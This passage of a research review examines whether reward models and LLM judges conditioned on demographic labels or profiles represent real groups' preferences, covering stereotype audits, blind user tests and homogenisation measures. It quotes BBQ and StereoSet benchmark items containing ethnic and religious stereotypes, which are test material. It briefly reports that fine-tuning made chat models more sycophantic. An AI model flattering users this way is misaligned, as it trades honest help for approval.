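$$\text{CM} = E\big[P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - E\big[P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If models predict a pair correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 40% of the time when not, the pair scores 0.55. A high score means that the models had to learn the pair itself, because they could not reliably predict it from the other annotators' data.

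Verhoeven and colleagues then examined which features of the answers and annotators were associated with high scores. In Community Alignment, annotator characteristics were the second most important type of feature, mostly because of people with no more than a secondary education, whose choices the models predicted much less accurately when the training data didn't include that group.

The apparent difference in taste between education levels may instead come from how the annotators were recruited. The group did not differ from other annotators in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. Anything else that changed between the waves would look like an effect of education.

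Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through people's prompts and preferences. The models may instead have memorised individuals. Each model trained on about four fifths of the annotators, which would normally include most of the less educated ones, so a pattern common to that group should have improved predictions for the members left out. Those predictions were poor, which suggests that little of what the models learned applied to the whole group.

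Either way, the finding is a warning for demographic conditioning, because a reward model given education as a label could attribute every difference between the two waves to schooling and apply those differences to users outside the study. Recruiting every group in every wave would prevent this. If the data has already been collected, developers can at least record each annotator's wave and check whether the difference between education groups persists within a single wave.

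The analysis identifies associations, not causes. It used a small language model with one billion parameters, but a reduced test with a larger model led to the same conclusions. In PRISM, which chat model wrote each answer mattered most, and annotator characteristics mattered only modestly.

### Blind tests with returning participants

All of these studies score predictions or model outputs, not people's own judgements of whether a personalised chat model serves them better. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, after nearly two years. Their tastes had apparently changed little, as 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

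Each participant talked to four chat models side by side, in four rounds of conversation, without knowing which was which:

- The unmodified model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as its developer Meta had released it.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after fine-tuning on all PRISM participants' choices.
- The individual model had the same fine-tuning plus a vector learned from the participant's own ratings.
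- The prompted model was an unmodified Llama, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, that received a description of the participant. By random assignment, the description contained either demographics alone or demographics with a summary of the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

| Model | How often people preferred its first answer | Final rating compared with the unmodified model |
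|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Describing the participant in the prompt made the chat model less popular, and the version with demographics alone did worst. It averaged 52 out of 100, compared with 59 for the version with a summary and 65 for the individual model. Fine-tuning the individual model added 5.8 points, so the unmodified model also scored about 59. The summary therefore brought no visible benefit, and the demographic profile accounts for nearly the whole drop in ratings. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompts minimal and mostly report the prompts together, but the 7-point gap between these two versions is larger than the gain from fine-tuning.

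Part of the penalty comes from length. The prompted models' opening answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones, and each additional 100 characters raised by 57% the odds that a participant would choose an answer. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be participants' favourites. The profiles may therefore have harmed the answers mainly by making them shorter rather than by filling them with stereotypes. The researchers also note that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts, so a leading model might handle a profile better.

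Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from other people's preferences. The pooled model gained 4.3 points over the unmodified one, and learning about the individual added only 1.5 more. The additional gain was statistically significant for ratings but not for the final rankings. Adjusting for answer length removed much more of the pooled model's advantage than of the individual model's, which suggests that the personal vectors captured something besides a preference for longer answers.

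Pooling may have worked so well because prompts already reveal a lot about their writers. If participants who ask about religion tend to want a certain kind of answer, a pooled model can learn to answer questions about religion that way. Kirk and colleagues suggest that returning participants who raised the same subjects as before would have benefited from this without the model having any personal information about them.

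The experiment did not include a chat model fine-tuned with group labels. The small gain from individual vectors makes a large gain from such labels unlikely, but labels could still help more than the vectors did. Each vector had to be learned from one person's few conversations, while the effect of a label for a large group can be learned from the choices of hundreds of people.

Higher ratings also don't necessarily mean better service. According to an automated grader, fine-tuning made the chat models more sycophantic (by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale) and more likely to present themselves as companions. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits, even after adjustment for length.

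Kirk and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could have replaced the participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, stated values and instructions for an AI, then had it rank the four models from transcripts of that person's conversations. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This was well short of what was possible, since the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

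Across all participants, its rankings correlated almost perfectly with the human ones (0.99), though this is not difficult with only four models to rank. It still ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the result that mattered most for personalisation. The order of the transcripts also heavily influenced its rankings, with the first transcript ranked best 34% of the time and the last 15% of the time.

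Participants also found passive methods, such as inference from demographics, less acceptable than methods based on their stated preferences and ratings. They rated passive methods higher on usefulness than on comfort or sense of control, so even a more accurate demographic model would not remove their main objections.

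## Audits of reward models for social stereotypes

Group labels barely improved accuracy in these experiments, but a label can still cause harm if it triggers associations the reward model already has. Researchers have audited trained reward models for such associations, usually without a group label.

A reward model can favour stereotyped text about a group, for instance by scoring a story higher when the nurse in it is a woman. It can also attribute stereotyped preferences to the group's members, for example by scoring a gentler, simpler answer about fixing a bicycle higher when the user is a woman than when the user is a man. A model could do either without the other. It could give low scores to every insulting sentence about Muslims and still score advice about sleep higher for Muslim users when the advice mentions religion. These attributed preferences are the main danger in demographic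 conditioning, but most audits test how models score text about groups.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven open reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project, one built on the language model DeBERTa and two on Pythia. All had done well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Elle ran the tests between March and November 2024 on models described in papers from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

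The audit began with 493 questions from OpinionQA, the collection of US opinion surveys. Elle gave the reward model each question with each possible answer in turn, then turned the scores into shares:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two answers. It gives an opinion distribution D_M for the model, which Elle compared with D_G, the shares of a group's members who chose each answer. The alignment between them is

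$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{D}(D_M(q), D_G(q))}{\mathcal{D}^*}\right)$$

where Q is the set of questions, 𝒟 is a distance between two distributions and 𝒟* is the largest value it can take. A score of 1 means a perfect match. For answers that form a scale, such as "definitely" to "definitely not", the distance counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

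How well a model matched people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger Pythia model. The ranking of groups by how well they were matched was more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same ranking for all seven. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), much lower for ethnic groups (0.30) and close to zero for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with little formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Elle reports similar trends on PRISM, but with weaker correlations, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

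The shared order may partly come from the measure. A reward model that scored four options almost equally would give each a share of about 25%. Its alignment would be 0.83 with a divided group whose shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but 0.65 with a more united group whose shares were 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. Models with near-equal scores would therefore all appear most aligned with the most divided groups, and people with strong ideologies would rank low. Elle did not compare the models with a flat distribution, which would have shown how much of the pattern this effect explains.

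### BBQ and StereoSet

Elle used two older datasets, which other researchers had made for language models, to test for stereotypes. One of them, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about nine traits, including age, disability, race and religion. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The options are the Muslim, the Christian and "unknown", which is correct because the text gives no evidence against either person. A longer version adds that the Christian confessed, which makes "the Christian" the correct answer. A model that relies on the stereotype will pick the Muslim in the short version and perhaps even in the long one.

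StereoSet gives a model three possible continuations of a sentence, one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one unrelated. For example, after a sentence introducing an Arab man, the continuations are that he is probably a terrorist, that he is a pacifist, and that a dog wants a walk. The unrelated option tests whether the model prefers continuations that fit the sentence.

On BBQ, UltraRM, Starling and LLM-Blender did best. Beaver and the DeBERTa model leaned towards stereotyped answers, while the two Pythia models leaned towards "unknown". Beaver never chose "unknown". After Elle removed that option, Beaver was right only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, and it chose the stereotyped answer in 60% of the items where the other answer was correct.

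UltraRM was one of the best models on BBQ, but on StereoSet it preferred stereotyped continuations for every type of group. LLM-Blender did so for racial groups. Beaver, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia model chose about equally among the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated continuations. A model that scores unrelated continuations as highly as the others has probably not understood the text, so this result is not evidence of fairness.

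In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) ran StereoSet on 27 newer and older models and studied five strong reward models closely. One of the five, developed by Skywork, looked neutral overall only because opposite tendencies cancelled out. The percentages in this table are calculated from the log-odds they report.

| Topic of the stereotype | Pairs | How often Skywork scored the stereotype above its opposite |
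|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

All five models leaned towards gender stereotypes and away from religious ones, but the religious result was statistically significant for only one model because there were so few pairs on religion. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured their opposites. Seven of the 16 favoured racial stereotypes and seven avoided them. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes.

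The results also depended on the test and its wording. ArmoRM, another of the five, showed no preference between sentences that differed only in a male or female pronoun, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. InternLM2-7B seemed to avoid stereotypes so strongly that it ranked irrelevant sentences above stereotyped ones in 56% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the model chose the relevant but stereotyped sentence 87% of the time, much like the other four. A developer who runs a single test with a single prompt could therefore clear a model that another test would flag.

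### What a label changes

Elle next put a group label in front of each OpinionQA question. For a woman, the label took one of three forms:

- a description, "I was born as a female";
- an instruction to answer as if female;
- a survey question about sex, followed by the answer "Female".

Elle tested labels for the groups within 12 traits, including age, income, race, religion and politics. If the reward models had represented these groups' opinions accurately, adding a label should have moved their opinion distributions towards the group's real answers. The effect sizes were 0.086 when the label was given as a description, 0.148 as an instruction and 0.064 as a question and answer, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small and 0.3 as medium. All three effects were statistically significant, but most models matched the target group better without the label. This part of the audit comes closest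 to testing what tastes the models assume a group has, and it suggests that they associated little with the labels, and often wrongly.

Labels had less uniform effects on StereoSet. Elle tested five of the models on it, leaving out Starling and UltraRM for lack of computing power. The table shows the share of statistical tests that were significant in each direction.

| Reward model | Towards stereotypes | Away from stereotypes |
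|---|---|---|
| LLM-Blender | 92% | 0% |
| Beaver | 73% | 0% |
| Pythia, larger | 22% | 8% |
| Pythia, smaller | 2% | 38% |
| DeBERTa | 0% | 72% |

Elle concludes that labels made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to reward stereotyped text, made DeBERTa less likely to, and changed the Pythia models only marginally. The directions in the paper's table agree with this, but the text describes the tests as comparing each model with and without a label, while the table's caption describes them as comparing the shares of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices. If the caption is right, LLM-Blender's 92% may reflect a preference for stereotypes that it already had without a label. Beaver and DeBERTa were roughly indifferent without one, so their results are harder to explain this way.

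Neither reading shows whether the models misrepresented any group's preferences. If a reward model scores a stereotyped sentence about Arabs higher after the words "I was born as a female", it is wrong about women only if women don't prefer that sentence, and Elle had no data on which sentences each group prefers.

A label has a much larger effect when only one of the two answers has it. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". A model trained on upvotes from a Reddit forum for legal advice chose the "I am a woman" copy about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" only to the worse of two different answers reduced the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%.

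These lines describe the author of an answer, not the user, so the experiment does not test assumed tastes. If the label were in the user's prompt, a general liking for it would cancel out between answers to the same prompt. But the study helps show where reactions to identity come from. Before training, the underlying language models differed in which identities they favoured. After training on Reddit votes, they mostly favoured "woman" over "man" and "black" over "white", although nobody had labelled the voters. Preference data can therefore teach a reward model to react to identity words, on top of what it learned from its original training text.

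Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect, with little loss of accuracy, by adding random identity lines to the training pairs without changing which response was preferred. This trains the model to ignore identity. A developer who wants scores to depend on the user's group could not randomize the user's label in the same way, because the model would learn to ignore that label too.

Reward models can also shift their scores in opposite directions given the same user description. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports an example using psychological profiles instead of demographic ones. When the profile described a distressed and vulnerable user, ArmoRM raised its score for an answer by 0.76, while a Skywork model lowered its score for the same answer by 1.12. If these shifts are predictions of what such users like, at least one must be wrong, but they may not reflect taste at all.

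### Stereotypes in image scores

Image generators provide the clearest evidence that rewarded stereotypes reach a system's output. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited reward models that score images, mostly for how well they fit a text prompt or how much people would like them. They compared the scores of matched images under the same prompt. Within each set, the person's race or gender changed while the pose, setting and other details stayed as similar as possible, though earrings or backgrounds sometimes changed too.

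The prompts described people's warmth and competence, power and beliefs, other traits, or occupations. Occupations shifted the scores most, accounting on average for 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps. The models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. Men also scored higher for many jobs where women are the majority, but the reverse did not happen. The gaps were smaller when a picture included a uniform or a workplace, so the models seem to rely more on gender when they have fewer other cues.

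The reward models HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest", which is a general preference for white faces rather than a stereotype about honesty. VQAScore ranked such pictures highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used the scores to improve generated pictures step by step. They started with pictures of people from different groups and gave a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". After optimisation with HPS, a classifier labelled 89% of the people who were not white in the starting pictures as white. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. A chat model trained on biased scores could drift similarly, but this experiment involved no chat models. It also included no information about the viewer, so it did not test whether reward models assume people's tastes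 from their demographics.

### Steering by stated values and style

A reward model may respond better when its prompt describes the user's values instead of the user's group. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to test this without demographic labels. Its 288 synthetic users combine each of 18 sets of values, selected from real answers to the World Values Survey, with each of 16 sets of style preferences, such as a taste for short, warm or confident answers. For questions from PRISM, GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both. Four LLM judges and two trained reward models then had to pick the answer that fitted the user's profile.

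The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without a user profile to about 75% with the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the model saw only the statements relevant to the question. A high figure was partly guaranteed, though, because Ghate and colleagues had kept only items that GPT-4.1 answered correctly under that condition. The lower accuracy with the full profile suggests that the models had difficulty finding the relevant facts in a long profile. When a user's values favored one answer and their style favored the other, the models chose the answer that matched the style more often, by 33 percentage points on average.

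These gains look much larger than anything Elle achieved with group labels, but both the tasks and the models differ. A profile stating that God is unimportant to the user nearly gives away which answer about faith is correct, while a label such as "aged 30–49" gives little indication of it. The synthetic users also always prefer what their profiles imply, whereas real people are less predictable. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who called a quality important favoured chat models that other people rated highly for it, but did not favour answers with more of the text features meant to measure that quality.

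Stated values do not remove a reward model's own leanings either. Without a profile, the six models generally preferred secular answers to traditional ones, and most preferred long, formal answers. Users who want something else depend on the profile to overcome these defaults.

### From stereotypes about people to stereotypes of taste

The closest evidence that reward models assign different preferences to different groups comes from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a man or a woman, or a Black or a white person, and chose requests where this should not matter, such as cooking instructions. A chat model answered both versions. The researchers kept only answers without gendered or racial words, and a Skywork reward model scored each one under both prompts. The reward model generally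 gave higher scores under the white and male prompts. After accounting for this, it still scored answers higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender.

Reinforcement learning amplified the effect of these small bonuses. Beforehand, the chat model had been trained on conversations that mentioned no people. To compare its answers to the two versions of a prompt, the researchers swapped the gendered or racial words and scored both sets of answers under the same prompt. The scores were almost the same at first, but after reinforcement learning, the answers written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher. LLM judges also found more differences in advice, tone and assumed ability, and more unnecessary remarks about identity. A training method that penalised the score gap kept it small but did not eliminate it.

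The experiment did not measure real people's preferences. The researchers decided, with help from language models, which requests should get the same answer regardless of identity. The reward model's bonus for answers written for Black users could therefore reflect either a preference those users actually hold or a stereotype. Even if the preference is real, whether to act on it is a separate question.

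To tell these apart, researchers would need members of both groups to judge the same pairs of answers, as annotators do for some prompts in Community Alignment. For groups g and h, the model's false difference on a pair is

$$\big[\hat{P}(A \mid g) - \hat{P}(A \mid h)\big] - \big[P(A \mid g) - P(A \mid h)\big]$$

where the terms with hats are the model's predictions and the others are the shares of real people who prefer answer A. If a reward model predicts that 70% of women and 40% of men will prefer the warmer answer, and the real figures are 55% and 50%, it has exaggerated a 5-point difference by 25 points. A full test would also compare the spread of preferences within each group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles improved the average accuracy of five out of seven language models only by making individuals more alike.

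Comparing models and groups could show whether results on BBQ and StereoSet are linked to errors about preferences. If stereotypes about people lead to stereotypes of their tastes, the models that most favour stereotyped sentences about women should also make the largest errors about what women prefer. A correlation could have other causes, such as weak language skills that hurt both results, so a stronger test would be to train a reward model to stop favouring stereotyped sentences and then measure again the false differences it predicts between groups' preferences. If those differences did not shrink, a good score on BBQ or StereoSet would not be evidence that a model is safe to condition on identity.

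## Conditioned model judgments compared with those of real groups and individuals

The most detailed comparisons so far between a model's judgments and those of real group members use LLM judges given a demographic label in the prompt. Most of these comparisons use ratings of single texts or survey answers instead of choices between two chatbot answers. The judges have not been trained on labelled preferences, so their errors reflect the language model's existing associations with a group, before a developer corrects them with annotators' choices.

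### Measuring the distance to a group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* compares 23 open models (4 to 70 billion parameters) with 971 annotators. The annotators had rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails or the intimacy of tweets, in datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues also used in 2025. Each text had about six ratings. The researchers left out groups with very few annotators, including non-binary and Hispanic people.

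The judge sees a text and five options, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The researchers record the probability it gives to each option, then compare this distribution with the ratings that, for example, women gave the same text. Their earth mover's distance (EMD), like the distance in Elle's audit, counts the steps that probability would have to move along the scale:

$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

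P_k is the total probability the model gives to the first k options, and Q_k is the share of the group's annotators who chose one of them. The similarity s is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model puts all its probability on one end of the scale and all the group's annotators chose the other. The effect of the profile is the similarity with a profile minus the similarity without one.

One Reddit comment expressed the hope that old men would stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The men gave it two 2s and two 3s, and the women gave it two 1s, a 3 and a 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted an average of 3.5 without a profile, 2.5 with a male profile and 1.2 with a female profile. It therefore predicted a gap of 1.3 points between men and women, though the two groups'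 real averages were equal. It also assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all" for women, though the four women's ratings ranged from 1 to 5.

The female profile still raised the model's similarity to the women from 0.64 to 0.67, because its prediction without a profile was even further from their judgments. A profile can therefore improve the similarity score while creating a false difference between groups and understating the variation within a group.

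### False differences between groups

Averaged over many texts and on a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators did overall. A Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions and chat, by 0.080. Women's ratings were within 0.003 of the average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails 0.027 less polite than average, but an Asian profile made the models rate them 0.029 more polite.

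Adding any profile can change a judge's ratings, so part of each shift is unrelated to the group. For example, every race and gender profile raised the instruction-tuned models' politeness ratings. The table uses the study's figures to subtract one group's shift from another's, which removes this shared effect.

| Difference in average rating | Real annotators | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
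|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 | +0.019 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.018 | +0.008 |

The instruction-tuned models still exaggerated the gap in offensiveness ratings between Black and White annotators by about half, and still predicted a gap between women and men that the real annotators didn't show. They predicted almost the right gap in politeness ratings between Asian and White annotators, but under every profile they rated emails as more polite than the annotators did. Black annotators rated emails as more polite than White annotators did, while the models predicted the opposite.

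A stereotype that women and Black people take offence easily would explain the results on offensiveness. The results on the other two tasks have no equally simple explanation, because the models got some gaps between groups nearly right and reversed others. Some of the gaps between real groups are also uncertain, since many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator.

The third column of figures covers base models, which have learned only to continue text. Profiles made 10 of the 11 base models more similar to the groups named in the profiles, and average similarity rose for every race and gender. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles made five more similar to the named groups, made five less similar, and made no difference to two. They moved these models closer to White annotators and to men, but further from women and from Asian and Black annotators.

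The largest loss was for Black women on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.087, equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step in the wrong direction. A developer who wanted Black women's judgments of offensive comments would have done better, on average, to leave the profile out. But without a profile, the instruction-tuned models generally matched White annotators better than Black ones, so leaving it out does not produce a neutral judge either.

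The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is weaker evidence about what the models know of groups than it seems. Base models overestimated how offensive comments were, so a profile that lowered their ratings brought them closer to almost everyone's ratings. Profiles tended to raise the ratings of instruction-tuned models, which moved them further from people's ratings. Across models and profiles, the correlation between the rise in offensiveness ratings and the change in similarity to people's ratings was −0.93.

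The same mechanism works in reverse for politeness. The judges' average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people, so raising the judges' ratings brought them closer to people's, even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

Larger models matched annotators better overall but did not benefit more from profiles than smaller models did. Rewording the prompt did not remove the harm. When the researchers presented the profile as the model's own statement in an interview ("I am White"), the average effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups tested, including White annotators and men.

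### Estimating what a group thinks on average

Instead of answering as a member of a group, a model judge can estimate what share of the group would find a comment toxic. Models compare well with people at this task. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments, each rated by about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people. Other participants and a range of language models then estimated what share of each group had called each comment toxic, without seeing any ratings.

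A single estimate of a group's opinions from each of three GPT models was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many group members would object, and women's estimates for men were especially inaccurate. For women's opinions, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

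That last result is weaker than it sounds, because an average of so few ratings is imprecise. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. The average of four women's yes-or-no ratings then has an expected squared error of 0.24/4 = 0.06. A model whose estimate was always 24 percentage points off would do as well. The finding still matters to a developer who can afford only one or two annotators from a group for each text, but a model can meet this standard and still estimate the group's views poorly.

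A model could even meet this standard while ignoring the demographic label. If it accurately predicted how toxic people in general find a comment, it would be roughly right about every group that mostly agrees with everyone else. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether estimates captured how two groups differed on each comment.

For differences between women and men, the correlation between predicted and real values was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people judging their own group, a gap that chance could explain. For differences between men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for people but between 0.05 and 0.08 for several large models, including GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. With less reasoning, GPT-5.1 did about as well as people. All these correlations are low, partly because the real differences are rough estimates. A share based on 15 people is typically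 off by about 13 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

Amin and colleagues found that reasoning models often applied the definition of toxicity themselves instead of estimating how people had rated a comment. This lowered their estimates, which made models that had been guessing too high more accurate and the rest less accurate. In one example, 89% of the non-binary annotators considered a comment calling men trash to be toxic, but Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and estimated 42%.

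Errors also tended to be larger for rarer and narrower groups. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, all 16 models tested did worse as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models did better on young men with little education than on young people as a whole.

Like *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, the study links systematic error to post-training. Gemma 3 12B's average error in estimating women's opinions rose from about 1 percentage point before post-training to 10 points after it, although its estimates became far more consistent. Neither study separates the stages of post-training, so these results don't show whether reinforcement learning, instruction examples or something else is responsible.

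### Which facts a profile contains

How useful a profile is depends on the question. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, had six models answer four surveys from the United States and Germany in place of the respondents. They chose 20 questions from each survey, 10 that divided respondents most and 10 on which respondents largely agreed. Each simulated respondent's profile contained five facts from the same survey, which could include attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

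On average, profiles brought the simulated answers closer to the real distribution, and they worked best on divisive questions. Without profiles, the models did better where most people agreed. The best profiles contained facts that correlated with the answer in the survey data. When Fröhling and colleagues asked the models to choose the facts, the results were worse, and the models often chose different facts when asked again.

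These scores compare only population totals. If a model swapped liberals' and conservatives' answers, and the two groups were the same size, the totals would not change. A model without a profile also tends to repeat its default answer, so almost anything that varied the prompts might improve the totals on a divisive question. The study is good evidence that relevant facts can restore missing disagreement, but it does not show that the models assigned opinions to the right people.

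Giving a model more demographic facts about annotators does not necessarily make its judgments agree better with theirs. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* tests every combination of the demographic attributes in five datasets, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For four of the datasets, it measures agreement with annotators by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On toxicity, Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 when the prompt included the annotator's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ+. On politeness, adding only race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

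When profiles helped, one to three attributes usually worked best, and the full profile was never the best. The comparison somewhat favours partial profiles, because eight attributes can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 noisy results is likely to look good. But chance alone would favour sets of four, of which there are 70, so the general decline with longer profiles probably reflects a real difficulty with them, at least for models this small.

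In this study, the strength of an attribute's influence on human ratings, which a developer might hope to use to choose attributes, did not predict which attributes would help a model. None of the 25 correlations, one for each combination of model and task, was statistically significant. But each correlation used only five to nine attributes, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

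### How the model learns who someone is

The effect of an identity can also depend on how it is signalled to the model. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six signals in seven chat models. Four of them either stated the user's age, gender or ethnicity or gave a name typical of the group, in either the user's message or the developer's instructions to the model. The other two were earlier conversations, one set written by real PRISM participants and the other by language models.

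For example, Gemma 3 27B's answer to a yes-or-no health question depended on how the user's gender was signalled. It answered "yes" when there was no signal, and "yes" for every gender when the signal was either kind of conversation. When the instructions stated the gender, it answered "yes" only for a non-binary user. When the user stated it, the model answered "no" for everyone. When the signal was a name, it answered "yes" only for a man. A researcher who tried only one signal could have reported a bias against men, a bias in their favour or no difference between the genders.

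Across all the tasks, which included medical, legal and salary advice, average responses under different signals correlated strongly, but the gaps between groups varied by signal. Explicit statements generally produced more bias than subtler signals. Weeber and colleagues measured how chat models treat users, so their results do not show which signal most accurately captures a group's preferences. But they suggest a risk for conditioned reward models. A developer might train one on profiles that state "gender: Female" and then use it with names or chat histories, and the model could respond quite differently to those.

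### Flattening in survey answers

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024 preprint, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) gives reasons to expect models to misrepresent groups and understate the variety within them. Online text rarely states its writer's identity, so models learn about a group partly from what outsiders write about it. Training also rewards likely text, which favours a group's most common views. In the study's experiments, models speaking as members of certain groups gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers, and the models' answers varied less than real people's. Changing the prompts and settings reduced these problems but did not remove them.

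*Alignment by Stereotyping* measures flattening person by person. The researchers took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, political and social attitudes, and had seven models predict each person's answers to 55 questions. A profile gave the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom

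$$\lVert m_u - c_g \rVert < \lVert h_u - c_g \rVert$$

h_u is person u's real answers, m_u is the model's predictions of those answers, and c_g is the median answers of the person's group. If someone's answers are 10 units from the group's median and the model's predictions for them are 6 units from it, that person counts as homogenised. When the researchers replaced the model's predictions with the answers of another real member of the group, about 50% of people counted as homogenised.

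They also replaced the profile with a conversation of up to five turns in which the user asked for career or investment advice. In the table, accuracy is the average correlation between a person's predicted and real answers. The conversation figures are averages over the two topics. The last column compares the group differences that profiles produced with the real group differences.

| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: conversation | Homogenised: profile | Homogenised: conversation | Group differences (real = 1) |
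|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% | 0.52 |

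Profiles improved accuracy for five models, and all five homogenised more than half of the respondents. The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the homogenisation rate depended on real group membership, shuffling people's group labels 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. For all five models, the rate was significantly higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones on all six attributes. The researchers conclude that the models became more accurate by replacing individuals with group prototypes.

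### Good predictions also move towards the average

The homogenisation rate cannot show that the models represent groups inaccurately. If a model predicted the exact median answers of each person's group, its distance from the group's centre would be zero, so it would homogenise nearly 100% of people, the worst possible result. Yet the median is an excellent guess when only a person's group is known. Such a model could also pass the permutation test, because its predictions would be closer to the person's own group than to a random collection of people.

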